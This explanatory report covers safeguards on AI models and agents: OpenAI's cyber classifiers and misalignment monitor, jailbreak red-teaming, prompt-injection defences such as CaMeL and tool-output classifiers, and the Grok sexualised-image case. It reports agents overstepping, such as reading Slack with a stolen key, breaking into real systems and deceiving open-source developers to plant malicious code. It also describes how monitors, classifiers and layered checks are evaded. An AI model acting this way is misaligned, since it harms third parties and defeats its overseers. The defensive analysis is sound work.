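OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering advice. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, got more modest results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but did not break into any fully hardened target. The rating therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own tests, though the company's conclusion delayed its own product.

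OpenAI says its safeguards for such a model have to cover the risk that an attacker uses Astra to break into a well-defended system, and the risk that Astra does something similar while working for an honest user. The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI built against weapons research look for forbidden content, so they mainly address the first risk, while the second needs a check on what the model does.

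### What each layer catches

A criminal might want Astra to find unknown flaws in a popular browser and combine them into a working attack. If the criminal asks openly, the model's training should make it refuse. OpenAI has also trained a stricter refusal setting, used for accounts it considers higher risk, that refuses most of the dual-use requests the standard setting allows. Refusals need no additional software, but if a disguised request fools the model, only a safeguard outside the model can stop the answer.

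The system-level classifiers provide that outside check. They follow the two-tier design from ChatGPT agent and now cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning guard similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides whether to block the reply. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. The classifiers are deliberately stricter than the model. For anyone outside the trusted-access programme, they block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits, including some work the model's training would allow.

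If the criminal disguises the conversation so well that the topic classifier, the first tier, doesn't recognise it as cybersecurity, the reasoning guard in the second tier never checks it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal signals much as Anthropic's probes do. These can detect signs of harmful content that the wording conceals. When the signals suggest such content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

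OpenAI also uses the model's internal signals to help identify the topic. The reasoning guard gets the conversation if either the text classifier or the activation classifier flags it, so a disguised request has to get past both. One disadvantage is that every new model needs its own activation classifiers, because the signals differ between models. Another is that OpenAI applies the pause only in higher-risk uses.

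These safeguards don't help much when the user's request is harmless but the model oversteps. In one simulated task, OpenAI had Astra investigate why a program was sending duplicate notifications, a request that a filter for cyberattacks would not flag. Astra took a secret access key from the program's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking the user.

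For this problem, OpenAI added a misalignment monitor, which it had first used inside the company. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and looks for steps the user did not authorise. It can pause or end the conversation, and some products then let the user review the action and decide whether to resume. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitor takes significant computing power. The monitor is also less reliable than it would have been with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour.

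The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Its coverage also depends on how a customer connects to Astra. For some requests that don't keep a record of the conversation, the monitor can alert the customer but can't connect the steps or stop the work automatically. OpenAI doesn't use the monitor in an older interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

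The criminal could instead divide the browser attack into small requests that each look legitimate, and send them from several accounts over a month. Detection after the fact is meant to catch this. When an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI can review its activity, apply the stricter refusal setting, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole business. This layer can expose a pattern that isn't visible in any single reply, but only after some of the replies have been sent.

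### Daybreak and the cost to defenders

All of these layers also hinder people who protect software. Security staff often need to write a small exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real and decide how urgently to fix it. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it eventually wants. It warned that this friction could affect long-running tasks and work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* also reports.

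Daybreak, which OpenAI also calls Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted defenders wider access. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply once they verify their identity. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers before expanding. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved users, completed 92%. On tasks involving authorised attacks to test a system's defences, standard Astra completed 7.4% and Daybreak Blue 76.9%. Daybreak Blue completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

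The wider access still has limits. Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced and less restricted cyber work. Users must also turn on extra account security, or they get standard Astra, which almost always refuses to write exploits, even for users with a good reason.

### Searching for universal jailbreaks by machine

OpenAI thinks any model of this kind will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. Human testers can try only a limited number of attacks, so the company also uses automated attackers such as GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, learns from the responses and tries again. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI said the search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 took computing equivalent to running one A100 graphics chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

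OpenAI says it improved GPT-5.6's system-level safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks found in this search. Each known jailbreak then becomes part of a regression test, which engineers rerun after later changes to check that the weakness hasn't returned. They also test systematic variations. The search for new methods then continues against the repaired system.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI replayed known cyber jailbreaks and variations on them on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that ask a model to turn known browser vulnerabilities into exploits. None produced a successful exploit. A search for new methods found more jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, not counting what the attackers themselves used.

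Many of OpenAI's attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which the public can't. This access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so finding none is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than it would be with ordinary access. It also means that an outsider might not have been able to find some of the new jailbreaks.

Four private companies also tested the guarded system. OpenAI showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, so they could concentrate on the weaker stages. A jailbreak counted if it unlocked behaviour that the policies forbid and left the model capable enough to carry it out. The companies found none that qualified, but OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent, which makes the result hard to compare with Anthropic's figures.

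### Why OpenAI did more work on the model

OpenAI concentrated on the safeguards around the model for GPT-5.6, but put more effort into the model's own training for Astra. The second danger, a model that acts without permission, helps explain the change. OpenAI argues that as models become more capable, monitoring can't replace good alignment, meaning that a model keeps to what people intend. Guardrails also protect only where someone has turned them on.

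In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, and its later analysis suggests the safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The incident prompted new tests of whether a model stays within its assigned target when no external control forces it to.

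One of these tests used the hardest ExploitGym problems, with an easier target planted in the software around them. A model could get the answer by attacking this decoy, but it didn't have permission to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at its highest reasoning setting without production safeguards, made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted services and is weak evidence about other situations.

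OpenAI also measured how well the model resists jailbreaks without its outer safeguards. Automated attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, to check whether Astra's resistance extended beyond the attacks it had seen in training.

| Type of jailbreak prompt | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
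|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison overstates it because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat older models. Astra did worst of the five categories on cyber prompts, failing 8.5% of them, and cyber is the field where OpenAI considers it most dangerous. A second test used attackers that adapted over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models.

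Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks didn't make it safer on every measure. Its average cyber safety score in ordinary chats was 0.970 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983, although Astra did better in the most realistic agent tasks. A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses legitimate requests, which OpenAI says may partly explain the scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family.

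Prompt injection results depend heavily on which attacks are tested. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and succeeded only as often as in OpenAI's test, the figure for Astra would have been about 3%.

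SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

### UK AISI's test without the cyber classifiers

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra for a different kind of overreach: whether it would leave a cybersecurity challenge to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. The challenges were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models producing the responses of the tools and websites.

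UK AISI concluded that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in these simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project and made useful contributions to win their trust before trying to add malicious code. It often asked for permission first but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

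According to OpenAI's summary of the test, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither figure measures how often Astra attacks outsiders in general.

UK AISI's comparison with earlier models appears to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other evidence for that claim, including a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because Astra may have learned to leave a test's own infrastructure alone, which the decoy test measured, without learning to leave strangers' software alone. If so, its training generalised less widely than the decoy result suggests.

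Astra may also have known that its targets were fake. Its reasoning often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. A model that attacks only targets it correctly recognises as simulated is less worrying, but UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. UK AISI was still investigating how much the belief that its targets were fake influenced Astra.

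The test ran with the classifiers switched off, so it measured the model rather than the product customers use. Only a rerun with the full set of safeguards would show how many of the 60 attacks the cyber classifiers would have blocked, or how many the misalignment monitor would have stopped in time. The result is still useful because it shows what would happen if the guardrails failed or, as in July, somebody turned them off.

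Testers can also switch off one layer at a time. If the first layer blocks an attack, the tester learns nothing about the layers behind it. Disabling that layer shows whether the next one would have caught the attack, and repeating this shows which layers fail together. OpenAI has allowed UK AISI to test its biological safeguards this way, and gave the institute versions of the model with some guardrails removed and access to the safety monitors' reasoning.

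Such tests also need guardrails. In one evaluation, UK AISI gave agents live internet access to download tools and told them to attack only a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers UK AISI had disabled to measure underlying capability. On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had since made to its evaluations and the work that remained. The Astra test avoided this danger because the model couldn't reach a real network, but a capable model can notice mistakes in an artificial internet.

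## Guardrails on what agents may do

In UK AISI's tests, the model itself overstepped, but an agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request if an outsider has planted something misleading in the material it reads. Suppose a bookkeeper has an AI assistant that reads her email and can pay invoices. She asks it to pay this week's invoice from Alder Paper, a regular supplier. A fraudster posing as Alder Paper has emailed her a €4,800 invoice with a note saying that the company has changed banks and giving a new account number, so the assistant sends the money to the fraudster.

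A filter on words can't detect this harmful payment because nothing in the wording of the messages shows that the account doesn't belong to Alder Paper. The bookkeeper's request is ordinary, and so is the email, since real suppliers do change banks. The assistant's reply, "I've paid the Alder Paper invoice", would pass any check for harmful content. The command to the payment system differs from a genuine one only in the account number.

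The fraudster could also hide an instruction in the email for the assistant to forward the firm's bank statements. That instruction adds an action the bookkeeper never asked for, while the forged account number changes a detail of one she did ask for. Some guardrails stop one of these attacks but not the other.

### Permissions and human confirmation

The firm can set its payment software to pay only accounts on a list of approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount, and give the assistant no way to edit the list. The forged account isn't on the list, so the payment fails however convincing the email was. Ordinary software makes the decision, as it does with the refund check in the airline's chatbot. A similar limit on whom the assistant may email would keep it from sending the bank statements to a stranger.

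Such a limit has to be enforced in the software. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a control written only into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, does not protect against prompt injection. It advises testers to bypass the model and send forged commands directly to the software that controls access. In this case, a tester would order a payment to an unlisted account and check that the payment software rejects it.

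Fixed limits can't settle every case in advance. If Alder Paper really changes banks, someone has to update the list, and many systems leave such decisions to the user. When Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that works in the Chrome browser in August 2025, users could grant or revoke its access to each website. Claude also asked their permission before high-risk actions such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called this the most open-eyed approach he had seen, but wrote that it "still feels doomed to failure". He thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

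One reason to doubt that confirmations add much protection is that people can start approving requests out of habit. If the assistant asks the bookkeeper to approve 40 payments a day and one in 2,000 is forged, she would see a forged payment about once every 50 working days. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, use the term prompt fatigue for the resulting habit of approving warnings without reading them. Attackers can exploit it, so OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to check whether urgent wording, confusion or repeated requests can get a bad action past the reviewer. Neither source measures how often people approve out of habit, so it is hard to say how much protection a confirmation adds.

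Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose that agents ask for approval less often. Under their proposal, reading the calendar needs no approval, moving a file to a shared folder may need a quick confirmation, and sending money always needs a stronger check, such as a second form of identification. The content of the request also matters. "Pay €4,800 to Alder Paper?" doesn't tell the bookkeeper that the account differs from the one she paid last month, which would give her a reason to phone the supplier.

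### A classifier on what tools return

Another guardrail checks each email, web page or record after the agent's tools fetch it and before the model reads it. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested this kind of guardrail against attacks on agents that use business software. Both work for the software company StackOne, and their own guard did best in the tests.

Their benchmark has 215 scenarios spread over 24 services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Each begins with a harmless request that leaves a detail unspecified. For example, a user asks the agent to email a summary to "the account owner" without giving an address, and a planted note supplies the attacker's address. Other attacks put the attacker's text into a message to the right person, or get the agent to include a malicious link in its reply. The forged invoice resembles the attacks that change the destination.

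For each run, a language model writes a new attack to suit the service, and the test software places it in a simulated copy of that service. The agent then carries out the user's request, and a language model judges whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the attacker gets the judge's comments and tries again, for up to five attempts in all. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both attacker and judge. GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the attempts again and agreed with Haiku in 92.1% of them on whether there had been harm.

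Without a guard, attacks succeeded at least partly in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. The rates for the other six models were all above 60%. These figures overstate the general risk, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had succeeded at least partly. They put more weight on the ranking of the models than on the rates.

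Two other types of attack almost never worked on any model. They tried to get the agent to change extra fields or use extra tools after the user had set an explicit limit, such as "update ONLY the description". The bookkeeper might therefore be safer if she names the account to pay, although she still relies on the model to follow her instruction.

The guard, AgentRedGuard, is a small classifier with 142 million parameters. Dingeto and Leeney trained it on 660 tool responses that contained attacks and 3,070 that didn't, and left four services out of the training data. They then compared AgentRedGuard with four open guards on 133 attacks from those four services and 110 harmless responses.

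| Guard | Main purpose | Attacks detected | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Harmful subject matter | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | Prompt injection | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | Jailbreaks | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Prompt injection | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| AgentRedGuard | Prompt injection in tool responses | 99.2% | 0% |

Llama Guard's result is unsurprising because a changed email address isn't violent, sexual or criminal on its face. The failure of the two guards built for prompt injection is more informative. None of the four guards had been trained on attacks inside tool responses, and these attacks avoid obvious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". ProtectAI's classifier flagged harmless responses more often than attacks, so using it here would be worse than using no guard.

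AgentRedGuard had an advantage because it was trained on attacks from the same source as the test. Dingeto and Leeney note that these attacks share surface features a small classifier can learn, such as fake audit-log entries and web addresses containing "compliance-relay". On attacks written by other companies' models, it detected 85.5% of those by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. A version trained without any changed-destination attacks still caught 81.7% of them. So the guard had learned more than one model's writing style, but it did less well on unfamiliar attacks.

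Its zero false positives come from only 110 responses, so the true rate could be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, an assistant that reads 200 emails a day would have about five wrongly blocked.

Dingeto and Leeney also reran attacks that had worked on three of the models, this time with the guard in place. The success rate fell from between 86% and 88% to about 11%. That is still far higher than the 0.8% of attacks the guard missed in the detection test, and Dingeto and Leeney attribute the remaining successes to the subtlest injections. Because the test reused earlier attacks, none of them had been written to evade the guard.

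AgentRedGuard might flag the forged invoice because of its note about a change of bank. If the fraudster drops the note and just prints a different account number, the email reads like any other invoice and contains little for a text classifier to flag. The guard also doesn't receive the user's request. Dingeto and Leeney tried adding the request to its input, but the classifier learned to recognise which set of examples the request came from. When they corrected for this, the request no longer affected the classifier's output.

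### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) divides work between two language models rather than trying to recognise attacks. The privileged model plans the work but never sees the contents of emails or other outside material. The quarantined model reads that material but can't use any tools. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025, building on an idea of Willison's, and Google DeepMind developed it.

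For the bookkeeper's request, the privileged model might write this short program:

```
email   = find_latest_email(sender="Alder Paper")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
send_money(to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number. The privileged model has finished planning by then and sees neither. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the bank statements, the quarantined model may read it but can't send anything, and no line of the program forwards a file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, from a formal model of this two-model design, that an injection can't add a tool call.

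This separation alone doesn't stop the forged invoice. The program is written to pay whatever account the email names, so the fraudster only has to supply the number. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), one label records the value's sources and another records who may read it. "Alder Paper" counts as trusted because it comes from the bookkeeper's request, but the account number is untrusted because it comes from an outside email.

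The labels stay with a value as the program uses it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes an address from an email, and the address is still marked untrusted when the program puts it in the "to" field of a new message. Similarly, if a bank statement is labeled as readable only by the bookkeeper and her accountant, the interpreter can refuse to send it, or text taken from it, to anyone else.

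Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of Python code. The policy looks at the tool, the values the program wants to pass to it and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues describe lets an agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. They write a rule for payments in formal logic, which amounts to:

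send_money is called ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source

This rule blocks the forged invoice because the account number came from the email, but it blocks a genuine invoice for the same reason. A practical version would have the program look up Alder Paper's account in the firm's own records, and would accept an amount from the email only if it matches a purchase order. CaMeL can enforce this policy only if someone at the firm thinks of it and writes it down.

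Strict policies can stop a lot of ordinary work. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. They ran each task again with their own extension of it, which checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Both versions blocked the same 17 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking. Another 22 tasks failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, though a stronger model might have avoided those failures.

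CaMeL also checks each call separately, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as one requiring the assistant to record every payment in the accounts before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension can express such rules, and it avoids starting a job that a policy would stop halfway through.

### What CaMeL costs and protects on newer models

Tallam and Miller (2025) put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL on every agent, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest,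 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures came from having to plan before seeing the data. If an email says that the invoice is on a supplier's website, an ordinary agent can read it and then decide to look there. A CaMeL agent can do this only if the privileged model included that possibility in its original plan.

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran each model on 949 tasks containing attacks. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The success rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark shows a drawback and no measurable benefit. The researchers caution that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to their target have worked on every leading model in a large public test.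 They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so these results don't show how well its checks on payments or private data work.

The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. Suppose one agent reads the bookkeeper's inbox and another makes payments. If the first sends the second a message such as "Pay this invoice", followed by the text of the fraudster's email, the payment agent treats the whole message as instructions from its user because it came from a trusted agent.

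Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database reached the messaging agent, which also emailed the details to an outside address. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps them apart. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but completion of the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

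CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the plan, but this assumes that the user's request is genuine and that the interpreter tracks labels correctly. Tallam and Miller point out that a fraudster may persuade someone to paste in a harmful request. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a known gap in label tracking. For example, a program might start with "safe to pay" set to yes and change it to no if an email contains a warning. If there is no warning, the value stays at yes and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined it.

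The guarantee also doesn't cover some harms. An attacker can influence which of the planned steps the program takes, for example by marking an invoice urgent if the plan pays urgent invoices immediately. Private information can leak through side effects. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who can see the details of refused requests may learn something about the private data behind them, but one who can see only which tool was refused learns nothing about that data. The assistant may also repeat the fraudster's message about new bank details in a summary, and the bookkeeper may act on it herself.

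### Red-teaming a browser agent

This design is harder to apply to an agent that works through a screen. A policy can check the meaning of a command to send money, but a command to click at a certain point could pay an invoice or close a window. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write long plans with many branches for what the screen might show. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They could still be tricked, for example by an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, which the agent clicked because its plan included dismissing cookie notices.

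Anthropic's browser agent relies on training and classifiers. Before releasing it as a pilot in August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards. By November, Anthropic was using an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

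Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, describes the current guardrails. Probes scan what each tool returns and warn Claude if the content looks like an attack. A classifier then checks each action against the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. By default, this classifier replaces the user's approval of every action, though users can switch back. Users now have fewer actions to approve, so approving out of habit is less of a risk, but the protection depends on another model classifying actions correctly.

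By this time, none of the attacks in Anthropic's original test worked against its newest models, even without the probes and classifier, so the company switched to stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers.

| Model in the newer test | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
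| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with current probes and classifier |

In November 2025, Anthropic's improved safeguards appeared to stop more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, the Opus 4.5 row shows that the best safeguards from that time stopped almost none of the stronger attacks. The results for Opus 5 may also change once red-teamers have had time to study the new guardrails. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, did slightly worse than Opus 5 with the same protection. Against Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all in low-severity scenarios according to Anthropic.

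VentureBeat reports that professional red-teamers attacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the Opus 5 system card reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Safeguards were presumably on, since the success rate without them was 3.8%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

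A fraudster can send far more than 15 emails, and repeated attempts make a successful attack more likely. VentureBeat reports that in tests where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a system through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. That model dates from February 2026, and newer ones do better.

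A classifier with a perfect score on these tests could still miss the forged invoice. The bookkeeper asked Claude to pay Alder Paper, and the proposed action appears to do that. A classifier that compares the action with the request would need Alder Paper's real account number to detect the forgery.

### Comparing the costs and guarantees

AgentRedGuard, the classifier on tool results, requires the least work from developers and users. It takes about 39 milliseconds per response on an ordinary processor, and users don't have to do anything unless it blocks something. Dingeto and Leeney don't report how many tasks agents completed with the guard on, so it's unclear how much it interferes with their work. Tallam and Miller say CaMeL roughly doubles the number of calls to a language model. They estimate that a job involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds, based on response times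 for GPT-4, an old model. CaMeL also requires developers to describe each tool's output in advance and maintain a policy for every tool, which can be a lot of work in a company with hundreds of tools.

| Guardrail | Effect on completed tasks | Delay | User's effort | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed permissions | Blocks anything outside the limit, including legitimate exceptions | Very little | Keeping the limits up to date | The limit holds if the software enforces it |
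| Human confirmation | Small, if the user answers | As long as the user takes | High if requests are frequent | None |
| Classifier on tool results | Not measured; few false positives in a small test | About 39 milliseconds per response | Very little | None |
| CaMeL | 13 to 22 percentage points fewer in one benchmark | About twice as many model calls | Dealing with tasks that a policy blocks | Outside text can't add an action, under the assumptions above |

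For paying invoices, the approved list gives the most protection for the least effort. It blocks payment to the forged account even if the model acts on the email, and it doesn't require a second model or a new way of planning. CaMeL is more useful when the assistant has many tools and nobody can list every safe recipient or action beforehand. It could keep the hidden instruction from adding a new action even if the firm hadn't anticipated the attack. A classifier is still worth adding to either, since its warning about a suspicious email may reach the bookkeeper before she approves a change to the supplier list.

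## Grok's image tool and the European ban on sexual deepfakes

An image tool can't check a request against a fixed list, as payment software can check an account number against a list of approved suppliers, because the harm in an edited photograph depends on who is in it and whether that person agreed to the edit. At the end of 2025, users of Grok's image tool made sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale, and the European Union responded by legally requiring guardrails on such tools.

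Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also works inside his social network, X. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that could alter real photographs, including by removing people's clothes. A short written request was enough, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge in sexualized images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then had Grok undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results publicly.

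The US government acted against Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, but Grok's users didn't need a jailbreak because they were using the image tool as X offered it.

### Estimating how many images there were

Two organisations independently estimated the scale. The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. It used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. According to heise online's *Analyses*, a conservative reading of the results suggests that 1.8 million of the more than four million images Grok made public over the New Year period were sexualised images of women.

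The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, a count given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images of children. It scaled both counts up to the full total:

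12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

Because the sample is large, sampling error could shift the first figure by only about 1%. The second figure is based on just 101 images, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes may matter more, since a person or a model has to decide which images are sexual and who looks under 18. The two totals don't conflict, because the newspaper counted only women and CCDH counted everyone.

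Both totals count sexualised images, whether or not they were illegal. The news aggregator Particle News, in *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*, notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the adults may have been editing pictures of themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 as child sexual abuse material and as a minimum. This goes further than CCDH, which estimated the number of sexualised images that appear to show children. Even if only a small share met the legal definition, the failure would be very serious.

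### Where an image guardrail can act

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a sexualised version. The developer can stop this at several points.

| Where the guardrail acts | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Wording that asks for nudity or sexual content | Rewordings, and requests that are harmful only because of the photo |
| The uploaded photograph | A real person's face, or someone who looks like a child | Whether the person consented; the age of someone who looks about 18 |
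| The generated image, before release | Nudity or sexual content, however the user asked for it | Whether the person is real and consented, if the check doesn't have the original photo |
| Who may use the feature, or where | Accounts without payment or proof of age; countries where the feature is off | Anything that a permitted user does |

Checking the original photo and the generated image together should work better than checking either alone, for much the same reason that Anthropic's exchange classifier checks a question and its answer together. A nude picture might be lawful art, but one made from a clothed photograph of an identifiable person is much more suspicious. Even together, the images don't show whether the person consented, so a developer can either refuse all such edits of real people or ask for proof of consent.

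X first restricted image editing to paying users, on 8 January according to The Decoder or 9 January according to Newswav. This reduced the number of possible abusers and probably made the rest easier to identify, but it didn't limit what paying users could make. X's first change to target the edits themselves came on 14 January, 16 days after the launch, when it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. Newswav's description of these restrictions would fit a check on the request, the photograph or the generated image.

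There is little evidence from retesting. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says that after 14 January, the standalone Grok app "reportedly" still undressed images of real people. If so, xAI had put its guardrail on one way of reaching the image generator but not on another. Vergnolle found that xAI offers Grok in three variants, so users could easily avoid a check built into only one of them.

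Blocking new images also doesn't remove existing ones. According to Particle News, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of minors were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

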